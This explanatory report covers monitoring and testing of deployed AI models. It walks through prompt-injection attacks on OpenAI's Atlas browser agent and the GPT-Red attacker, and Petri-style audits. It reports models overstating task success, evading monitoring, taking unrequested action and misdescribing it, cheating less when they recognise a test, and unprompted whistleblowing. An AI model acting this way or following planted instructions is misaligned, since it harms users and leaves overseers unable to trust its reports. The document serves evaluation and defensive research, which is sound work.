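Before launch, the team should also agree which results will stop the rollout and who can order a rollback to the previous version. The rule should cover experts' doubts as well as scores. It might also require a closer look when approval suddenly jumps, since flattery can cause this. A rollback is quick only if the old version is ready to run. It will not reverse actions an agent has already taken, such as deleting files or sending emails, so the team needs a log of them.

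Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops lacked some of the groundwork for this. They wanted performance baselines and agreed-upon "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. They also lacked reliable reference answers to judge outputs against, and did not know whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on sale. Some complained that logs were scattered across systems, and others were unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. One called the uncertainty in monitoring results "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The workshops collected opinions and did not measure how common these problems are, but the post-mortems show that even leading providers have struggled with some of them.

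### What a deployer can do about a rented model

A deployer that rents a model cannot inspect the provider's servers or undo its updates. Its options depend on what the provider has changed:

| What changed | Example | What protects the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Staying on a fixed version, where the provider offers one |
| The servers | Claude, August 2025 | Frequent tests of its own and a fallback |
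| The product around the model | Claude Code, spring 2026 | Using the API with its own prompt and settings |

The deployer's most useful tool is a small set of regression tests drawn from its own work. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims letters could take 200 old letters that staff have already sorted and run them through the live system every night. The set should include many letters that the model almost always sorts correctly, so that a few errors stand out. When the provider offers a new version, the insurer can run both versions on the same letters before switching. It should also log the model version, prompt and settings behind each answer, and set the reasoning level itself where it can, because the provider may change the default.

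Status pages are a poor substitute for these tests. OpenAI says in its October notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) that it reports availability in aggregate and that availability for individual customers may differ. A service can also be fully available while giving worse answers.

For essential work, the deployer needs a fallback, such as another model, another host for the same model, or staff who can take over. Another host would have helped in August 2025, when misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, compared with 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. But Bedrock was the last to get the fix. A contract can also require notice of changes and a period in which the old version stays available.

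### Reading logs without exposing users

Reviewing logs means reading what people have told a chatbot, which can conflict with their privacy. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not reported, and says this made the 2025 bugs harder to investigate. The conflict is sharper when the fault is flattery, because flattery can do the most harm when people ask for deeply personal advice, and those conversations are also the most private. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that people had come to use ChatGPT for such advice.

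Providers can do some monitoring without anyone reading private conversations. They can send invented prompts through their live servers, where a stray Thai word will appear in the answers as readily as it does in a customer's. Software can also count words across millions of conversations, but someone must first suspect a problem with a particular word, such as "goblin".

Other tools, such as Anthropic's Clio, summarise real conversations in aggregate. According to its developers, cited by Rao and colleagues, Clio involves a trade-off between privacy and detail and cannot establish what a user intended. Removing names protects privacy only partly, because timestamps and details of an agent's activities can still identify a person. Some developers of monitoring tools accept that their tools will have access to private material, and assume that the data will stay inside the organisation, protected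 by other safeguards.

Providers can also rely on conversations that users choose to report. This respects users' wishes but skews the sample, since users who enjoy flattery are unlikely to complain about it. To measure flattery, a provider probably has to let a few people read a random sample of real conversations, ideally from users who have agreed to it.

Deployers' logs may also contain customers' personal data that they cannot legally pass to the provider without consent. An insurer that finds a fault in how the AI handled a real claim may have to reproduce the fault with an invented claim before reporting it.

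## ChatGPT's browser agent: automated red-teaming of a deployed product

ChatGPT's flattery of its users and the Thai words in Claude's English answers were unintended faults, but a browser agent also faces deliberate attacks. In 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent mode in which ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Any email, calendar invitation, shared document or web page the agent reads may contain a prompt injection. Because the agent can take many of the same actions as its user, a successful injection could make it send money or delete files.

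In December 2025 OpenAI shipped a security update for the agent after its own attack model found a new class of injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of these injections. The attack model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. Since the update, the agent detects this injection and asks the user how to proceed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

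### How the attacker learns

The idea of having one language model attack another goes back to Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Early automated attackers had a limited repertoire. They often repeated known attacks or invented new ones that did not work, as OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* explains. For Atlas, OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. The loop runs roughly as follows:

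1. The attacker receives a goal, such as making the agent send an email its user never asked for, and proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the target, here the browser agent, as if it had met the injection during an ordinary task.
3. The attacker gets back a full record of the target's reasoning and actions, revises the injection and tries again, usually several times.
4. The attacker commits to a final version, and a judge decides whether the target carried out the goal.
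5. The verdict becomes the attacker's reward, which makes successful strategies more likely in later rounds.
6. Engineers train a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked, adjust the safeguards around it, and run the attacker again.

The record in step 3 is much more useful to the attacker than a pass-or-fail result because it shows how the target responded at each stage. It also includes reasoning that OpenAI does not show to customers, which gives the in-house attacker an advantage over outside attackers.

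Most earlier automated attackers aimed at simple failures, such as making a model print a certain phrase. The Atlas attacker could lead the agent through tens or hundreds of steps towards a harmful result. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI published no success rates for Atlas before or after the update, and it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

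### GPT-Red, the successor

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a stronger attacker of the same name in July. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and a group of targets learn at the same time. GPT-Red was rewarded for each valid failure it caused, and the targets were rewarded for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, since an agent that refused everything would be safe but useless. Some of the training used screenshots of web pages, which is how a browser agent such as Atlas receives them.

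In the accompanying paper, also called *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the rules that kept the attacks realistic. GPT-Red could alter only one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unprotected files. If it broke the rules, it received no reward. In early experiments with a single target, the attacker settled on a narrow class of attacks, but with many targets it learned to look for each one's specific weaknesses.

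GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation of the system, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Weaknesses found in a simulation can therefore exist in the real product, at least when the two are similar.

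OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. One family of attacks had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What an attack success rate measures

By OpenAI's count, only about one in 2,000 of the direct injections that GPT-Red writes still works on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a direct injection, the attack is in a message to the model. A browser agent's main problem is the indirect kind, which arrives in a web page or an email. OpenAI's two accounts contain several other failure rates for GPT-5.6:

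| Test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Replay of indirect attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | Below 4% |
| Attacks, datasets and subject areas held back from training | 11% to just under 50% |

OpenAI picked some of the attacks in the last row because they were especially strong. Wallace and colleagues add that some test cases are ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which can make a perfect score impossible. The third test left out the safeguards that surround the model in a real product, so it probably overstates the danger to users. The figures measure different things, so a company could make itself look better or worse by choosing which one to report.

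*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when two attack success rates can be compared. It points out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because the figure is usually the share of goals an attacker achieved, with any number of attacks allowed per goal. Two rates are comparable only if the testers pursued similar goals, counted attempts in the same way, and used judges that make similar errors.

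Attack goals labeled harmful are not all equally harmful. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined used 160 "harmful" requests to test jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer questions it should refuse. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly breached OpenAI's policy. A model could still count as unsafe for giving sensible answers to the others.

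A judge's errors can also make two systems with the same failure rate look different. In an example from the same paper, both systems fail half the time, but they appear to fail 46% and 60% of the time when scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each.

The number of attempts can matter even more. One research team reported that its jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for a rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the team had taken the best of 392 responses for its own method and a single response for the rival. They then simply sent each of the 160 requests, undisguised, 50 times to one of Meta's Llama 2 models. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model, although with a slightly different judge.

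### What repeated attempts do to the rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. A tester could honestly report any of these figures for the same model.

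An average success rate can also hide how the risk is spread across goals. Suppose a tester has 100 goals and an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every goal has a 1% chance, the tester should expect to achieve about 63 of them after 100 attempts at each. If attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other 99 always fail, the tester will achieve only that one. The developer would need to harden the model generally in the first case but make only a single repair in the second, and a reader needs the results for each goal to tell the two cases apart.

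Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the formula can understate their chances. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that revised its work after each response succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate attempts. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a practice site run by their security firm, Dreadnode. Only 2% of the attempts succeeded, but users averaged about 32 attempts per challenge and eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took up.

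The number of attempts an attacker needs is a useful measure of a defence. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a prompt injection contest, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before they first got past a text classifier, and 506 before they first got past a defence that used a language model as its judge. The counts varied enormously between teams. A defence that forces hundreds of failed attempts gives the provider more chances to notice the attacker, if someone is monitoring for such attempts.

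### A found failure and an empty search

When a red-teamer finds an attack that works repeatedly, and a person confirms the judge's verdict, that version of the system has the weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". It does not require a large sample or a fair comparison, but it also does not show how often users will encounter the problem.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean tests are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day at a million daily uses, and that limit does not hold against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two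 of the defences, a fixed set of known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against both. The 0% in the table above is therefore the least reassuring figure there, because it comes from replaying old attacks.

How much should an empty search change anyone's mind? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate it. Let a be the chance that the search would break a weak system, and b the chance that it would break a strong one. If the search finds nothing, then

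new odds that the system is weak = old odds × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

Suppose a system is equally likely to be weak or strong. If a search breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, its failure to break this one multiplies the odds that the system is weak by 0.1/0.9, making it nine times as likely to be strong as weak. If the search instead breaks 85% of strong systems, a failure multiplies those odds by 0.1/0.15, making the system only 1.5 times as likely to be strong as weak. An attacker that breaks nearly everything is good at finding weaknesses, but a high success rate alone does not make its rare failures informative.

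Kaur, who works at a security firm, also thinks critics have been too hard on clean results. A modest set of tests can be good evidence against common failures, though almost worthless as evidence against rare ones. For example, 520 independent tests without a failure shift the odds towards a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but towards 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

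GPT-Red broke nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5, so its low success rate against GPT-5.6 is informative. But GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and it may have learned to recognise patterns in those attacks as well as to resist injections in general. OpenAI partly addressed this by excluding some attacks and all of agentic coding from the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of those tests, which suggests that some of its resistance is general. However, GPT-Red also wrote some of the excluded attacks, so a capable attacker from another laboratory would provide a better test.

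### What human testers still add

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues considered human red-teamers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defence. The more than 500 participants in their online contest collectively succeeded in every scenario. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that in a copy of another contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people succeeded against the same model in 13%.

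*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that the 464 participants in that contest made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The successes were 3% of all attempts, or 13% of the 67,634 attacks that participants chose to submit for judging.

GPT-Red's lead came partly from its access to the target. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the human contestants when it wrote attacks without testing them, and much better when it had repeated access to the target. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too. The contestants could also test attacks before submitting them, but the researchers did not give people and software equal time and tools.

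Mulla and colleagues found that Crucible users who automated at least some of their work solved 69.5% of their challenges, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Mixed approaches made up more than half of the automated group. People who write attack software may also be more skilled to begin with. In some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people working by hand were about five times as fast when they succeeded.

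Human testing is expensive to repeat. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven experts worked a total of 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, and 386 worked on at least one model, which comes to about $52 per successful attack. Spending $20,000 is reasonable for a major release, but few companies would do it after every change to a system prompt.

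People are still useful because they can question the set-up of the test, while GPT-Red works from a goal and a place to put its attack that somebody else has chosen. Wallace and colleagues caution that their result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better, since people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it missed. They also say it has had less training on attacks that use images or span a long conversation.

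Outsiders have kept finding problems. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that in June 2026, six months after the Atlas update, the security company LayerX tricked Atlas and other AI browsers into leaking credentials. The same month, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026) describes as switching off live browsing, agent mode and the research tool so that an injection has fewer ways to steal data. This protection is stronger in principle because it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. But TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that in November outside researchers got around Lockdown Mode and reached a user's entire chat history, and OpenAI had to issue a patch. The weakness was in the application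 around the model, so an automated attacker that tests only how the model responds to hostile text would probably miss it.

### Continuous testing or a show of safety

The main advantage of automated red-teaming is that a provider can repeat it. Any change to a browser agent's model, instructions or tools could reopen an old weakness. An automated attacker can start testing a new version the same day and cover many more combinations of task, goal and web page than a human team could. The provider can add each successful attack to its regression suite, but it should also run a fresh search for each version, because a model can learn to resist the old attacks without becoming much safer. Since OpenAI builds its attackers from its latest models, they should improve as the targets do.

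Retesting also has to include ordinary tasks. An agent that ignores every instruction in an email will resist injections, but it will be little help to someone who asks it to deal with their inbox. OpenAI says it checked GPT-5.6 for lost abilities and needless refusals and found its normal capabilities unaffected.

Critics worry that companies will use such exercises mainly to reassure people. Feffer and colleagues argue that treating red-teaming as an answer to every concern about a model's safety "verges on security theater". They studied six exercises, and the organisers of only three published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. The researchers also drew up a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise, covering what level of risk is acceptable, whether anyone could reproduce the exercise, who must fix the problems, and how they will check that the fix worked.

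The Atlas programme does reasonably well on the last two questions. OpenAI found an attack, retrained the agent and showed that the new version caught it. It has also published its method, many examples and some unflattering failure rates. Its record on the first two questions is much weaker. OpenAI has not said in these accounts what failure rate would lead it to restrict or withdraw the agent. It built both the attacker and the target and set the scoring rules. It also keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals cannot use it, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

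OpenAI could let a trusted outside team run GPT-Red on its premises and choose the goals. For each release of the agent, it could also publish the version tested, the goals, the number of attempts at each goal and the judge's error rates. Readers could then tell whether a falling success rate meant a safer agent or an easier test.

A company that uses a browser agent can limit the damage from a prompt injection without knowing the agent's failure rate. If the agent has no access to the company's bank account, for example, even a successful attack cannot make it send money from that account. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need, to read confirmation requests before approving a purchase or an email, and to give it narrow tasks instead of telling it to take "whatever action is needed".

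## Petri: using AI agents to audit a model's behaviour

OpenAI trained its attackers to find inputs that get past a defence, but many failures happen without an attacker. The GPT-4o update flattered people who had asked ordinary questions, and a coding agent may delete a failing test and then report success. To learn how readily a model does such things, testers have to put it in many plausible situations and watch what it does. Building these situations by hand is slow, because each one needs its own emails, files and software tools. Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses other AI models to do most of that work.

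### How an audit runs

A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation and the behaviour to look for. It might make the target, the model being tested, an office assistant at an invented company, with evidence of wrongdoing buried in the documents it has to summarise. A second model, the auditor, turns this into a conversation with the target. It writes the target's standing instructions and plays the user and the tools, so when the target opens a file, the auditor makes up the contents. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript on traits such as deception, flattery and self-preservation, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

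The first study covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's, while GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and two Gemini 2.5 models had the highest. Anthropic built the tool and chose the scenarios, so its own model's first place deserves some caution. The company called the evaluation "very provisional" and said Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate in its output about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison.

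Some targets tried to act as whistleblowers, reporting their invented employer to outsiders without being asked. A few did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. The researchers then changed one detail of the scenario at a time. Models reported less often when they had less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not involved, or when the wrongdoing was less serious. Petri suits this kind of experiment because a researcher can change the scenario by editing a sentence.

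### A tendency in the chosen scenarios

A Petri score is an average over scenarios that somebody chose, so it depends on that choice, whereas a single working attack is enough to prove a weakness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 90% of runs of one scenario and 2% of runs of another. A test with equal numbers of runs of each gives 46%, and a test with one run of the first for every nine of the second gives 11%. Neither number predicts how often customers will see misbehaviour, because that depends on how often they create the first scenario.

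Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) accordingly treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models. That version ran 181 scenarios with two auditors and had judges from three companies score every transcript, for 1,086 scores per model. Because six of these scores come from each scenario, they provide less evidence than 1,086 independent scores would. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misdescribing them when questioned.

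The auditor's instructions also affect the result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a test environment on Petri to see whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor told to look for misalignment. When given a harmless task about improving a model's maths, the auditor sometimes changed it to training models to do pupils' homework rather than explain it, and some targets refused to help. A tester who counted only refusals would have blamed the target for refusals caused by the auditor's change.

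Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation tools, so that outsiders will see the tool's results as neutral. Anthropic still runs a much larger audit of the same kind on its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports about 4,100 sessions drawn from about 2,100 scenarios. In some sessions, the model had real tools on isolated computers. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than the earlier Opus 5. It helped somewhat more with misuse and more readily believed claims of permission it couldn't check, but it was less likely to ignore explicit limits or to say falsely that a task was finished.

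Anthropic lists very long tasks, teams of agents and languages other than English among the audit's blind spots. The audit can also miss rare behaviour. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found that the model worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses. Even if an audit found no failures in 4,100 sessions, the rule of three would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.07%. An audit can partly make up for this by creating the conditions in which a rare behaviour becomes common, but only monitoring real use can show how often those conditions arise.

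### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes matter most when failures are uncommon. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2% of them, and of evading monitoring in about another 2%. If the true failure rate is 2%, and a judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 3% of good transcripts, then in 1,000 transcripts it will flag 18 of the 20 failures and about 29 of the 980 good ones. The tester would then report 47 failures, or 4.7%, more than double the true rate.

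The tester can recover the true rate with the same correction that a provider can use on a flattery classifier:

(observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate) = (4.7% − 3%) / (90% − 3%) ≈ 2%

The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify which flags are wrong, and here 29 of the 47 are. The uncorrected score also understates differences between models. A second model with a true rate of 4% would score about 6.5%, which is about 1.4 times the first model's score, although its true rate is twice as high.

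The correction also depends heavily on the false positive rate, which people have to measure by reading transcripts. If they read 300 good transcripts and find that the judge wrongly flagged 3% of them, the true rate could be from about 1.5% to 5.5%. The corrected failure rate could then be from zero to almost 4%, even if the other two numbers are exact. With 3,000 good transcripts, that range narrows to 1.2% to 2.6%.

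Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5 and three Claude models, and their judge flagged a small share of sessions as sabotage. Every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm, usually because the model had a reasonable excuse for doing something less than ideal. With no confirmed sabotage, the researchers had no real examples for tuning the judge, so its sensitivity remained unknown.

Human reviewers can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct accusation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice describes skimming some sessions in which a grader had accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that the accusations looked like bugs in the grader. After reading the code more closely, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers it was using and that the grader was right.

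Better design improves judges, but favouritism is harder to remove. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 65 transcripts and found that a judge scoring one trait at a time agreed with people more than one scoring every trait at once. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Mythos 5.1 did not judge its own audit (the earlier Mythos 5 did), but a judge with this kind of bias has different error rates for different targets, so applying the same correction to every target would not fix the comparison. Using judges from several companies, as Petri 2.0 does, is a partial safeguard.

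### Models that notice the test

Even a perfect judge can only score what the target did in the test. In the UK institute's sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. These counts are a rough guide to what the models had noticed, because a model may mention the possibility and then act as if the situation were real, or recognise a test without writing anything down. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

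Signs that models can recognise tests became stronger in 2026. In March, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had in some cases worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. By November, Anthropic was using an investigator model to examine each audit transcript, with tools for reading the target's internal activity, and a judge to score how far any recognition of the test had influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 passed the threshold on this score, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

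In June, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that awareness of being tested had risen markedly but had so far had "only modest behavioral effects". A small experiment by peralice in November points to a much larger effect in a newer model. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task that tempted models to cheat, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative. If the effect is general, it is large enough to make an audit unreliable. A model that cheated in 34% of real tasks and 7% of the tests it recognised would cheat in about 20% of an audit's tests if it recognised half of them.

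Cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives the 43% figure but barely estimates how the model's choices changed, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, since without the direction readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look too safe or too dangerous. An easy first step would be to repeat a sample of audits with and without an explicit notice that they are tests, as peralice did. This would still miss part of the effect if the model already suspected a test without the notice.

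### Making tests more like real use

Souly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of clue that a model is being tested. Some come from the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously fake results, and testers can remove them. Others come from the task. Putting a model in charge of research on its own replacement suggests a test, however convincing the files are. The institute copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code and ran ordinary tasks through the copy. When models were asked to tell these sessions from real ones, the best was right 62% of the time and most did worse than guessing, but the sabotage scenarios still stood out as tests.

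Petri 2.0 targeted the first kind of clue. A classifier checked each of the auditor's moves and sent back implausible ones, and researchers rewrote the scenarios with more background detail. Together the changes cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But temptations now appeared later, among mundane material, which made them easier to overlook, and several models took less unrequested action. Anthropic thinks some of them probably never noticed the temptation, so a lower score in the newer version doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour.

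Ahlqvist and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK institute and Anthropic, tried two further remedies. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each move, a copy of the target criticises them, and the auditor uses the most realistic one. The second remedy, DISH, runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use, such as Claude Code, and is available as an add-on to Petri's third version. The researchers then showed a copy of the target pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and counted how often it picked the audit as more realistic, which would be about 50% of the time if the imitation were perfect.

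| Target | All scenarios: Petri alone → with critique refinement | Coding scenarios: Petri alone → with DISH |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

In coding scenarios, combining the two worked better than using either alone, but the model being tested still identifies most of these audits as tests.

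More realistic tests also uncovered different faults. In the cruder tests, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was drastic action such as emailing a regulator, which largely disappeared once the scenario included a person it could turn to. Sonnet 4.6 refused blatantly harmful requests but went along with some that were introduced gradually during routine work. Opus 4.8 more often reported doing things it had not done. These changes suggest that the cruder scenarios gave a misleading picture of which faults to worry about. They don't measure the effect of evaluation awareness, because the scenarios themselves also changed and sometimes strayed from the seed instruction.

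A more direct approach is to start from real work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 public coding-agent sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a Petri auditor continue it towards one of three temptations, such as using a colleague's password found in a nearby file when the target's own fails. They ran 900 audits on three models. A judge comparing a sample of the audits with other real sessions preferred the audit 42% of the time, almost the same as the 43% for the original sessions. It preferred scenarios that Petri built from scratch 29% of the time. The target showed some hint of suspicion in five of the 900 audits, compared with one in 100 real sessions. However, a sharper target might notice more than the judge did.

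The three models had different weaknesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro was most likely to use the colleague's password, though no model did so in more than about 6% of audits. GPT-5.6 Terra most often got around a lock on a file. Kimi K3 most often treated a question, such as why some code was slow, as an order to change the code. When the project's instructions forbade getting around the lock, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 did not. A company choosing a coding agent could use this result to see which models' behaviour a written rule will fix.

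However, real sessions become less useful for testing as models change. Anthropic also starts some of its audits from its staff's own sessions, but it does so sparingly, partly because the older model's half of the conversation may be unlike anything the new model would have written. Testers who rely on recorded sessions therefore need a steady supply of recent ones, and for anything more private than public code they also need the users' permission.

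## Deepfake detectors tested on media from the real world

Tests of deepfake detectors, like audits of a model's behaviour, are hard to make realistic. For years researchers mostly trained and tested detectors on fakes from laboratory collections, where the best detectors came close to a perfect AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item). Many of the same detectors do little better than guessing on fakes from social media.

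### What a detector looks for

Developers usually train a detector on labelled examples of real and fake media, so that it learns to give the fakes higher scores. It can use any difference between the two groups, including traces that people can't see.

Some traces come from how a generator builds an image. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, mention checkerboard textures and regularly repeating patterns in images from older generators, and residue left by removing noise step by step in images from newer ones. Software can find repeating patterns by splitting an image into frequencies, like splitting a chord into notes.

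Video offers more clues, and some detectors compare successive frames for motion that a camera would not have recorded. Others check whether the mouth movements match the words. *X-AVDT*, for example, runs a clip backwards through a video generator and examines how the generator's internal signals link speech to facial movement. Pulse detectors look for slight changes in skin colour as the heart pumps blood.

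A newer approach starts with a large model already trained to represent ordinary images, video or speech. The model turns each item into a list of numbers, and developers either train a classifier on those numbers or adjust the whole model.

### Why the traces disappear

A detector that looks for a particular trace works only while generators leave that trace. One pulse-based detector had an AUC of 0.999 on older face swaps. When *PulseGuard* (2026) tested it on recent fakes of people talking, its AUC was 0.576, and it did no better than chance on three of the seven generators.

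Compression is a separate problem for detectors. Social media platforms shrink and re-encode uploads, which removes fine detail and adds new patterns. Phone lines alter voices in a similar way.

A detector may also have learned something unrelated to forgery. *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026) trained simple classifiers using only the file size and length of videos. They reached an AUC of about 0.85, even when trained on one collection and tested on another. A detector that relied on such a shortcut could score well in the laboratory without examining faces.

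### Fakes that people had shared

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the usual baseline test of real-world performance. It uses 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as possible fakes in 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit checking service. The items came from 88 websites and were in 52 languages.

On real-world media, open-source detectors' AUC was an average of 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in the detectors' original papers. The researchers report a 50% drop for video, but their scores for the three main video detectors imply about 41%. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, so a detector that falls this far from a nearly perfect score does little better than chance.

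The researchers then retrained the open detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial models. The best AUCs were:

| | Open, as published | Open, retrained | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Retraining greatly improved results on video and audio, but both parts of the collection came from the same year, so the result doesn't show how well a retrained detector would perform on the next year's fakes. The audio figures also overstate how well commercial tools perform, because when the researchers could not trace a recording to a source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

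Some weaknesses remained after retraining. Audio detectors were 18% less accurate on clips with background music, a common addition to deepfakes. Video detectors were 17% less accurate when only some of the faces were fake.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of tools on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents, mostly in the United States. The best academic detectors had AUCs of 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. Three detectors from a US defence research programme scored no higher than 0.57 on images and 0.66 on videos. The best commercial tools reached 0.96 and 0.78, and GPT-5, a general-purpose model, reached 0.97 and 0.85. The researchers suspect that paid chatbots benefit from looking things up online, which would help only with fakes that people have already written about.

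Paying for a tool did not guarantee a good one. One commercial image tool had an AUC of 0.39, worse than guessing. Several vendors advertised accuracy above 98%, while four of the image tools got less than 65% right. Hive's video tool had the best AUC of the three commercial ones, but at the standard threshold it passed 66% of the fake videos as real. (The paper's text once describes this as the opposite error, but its figures add up only this way.)

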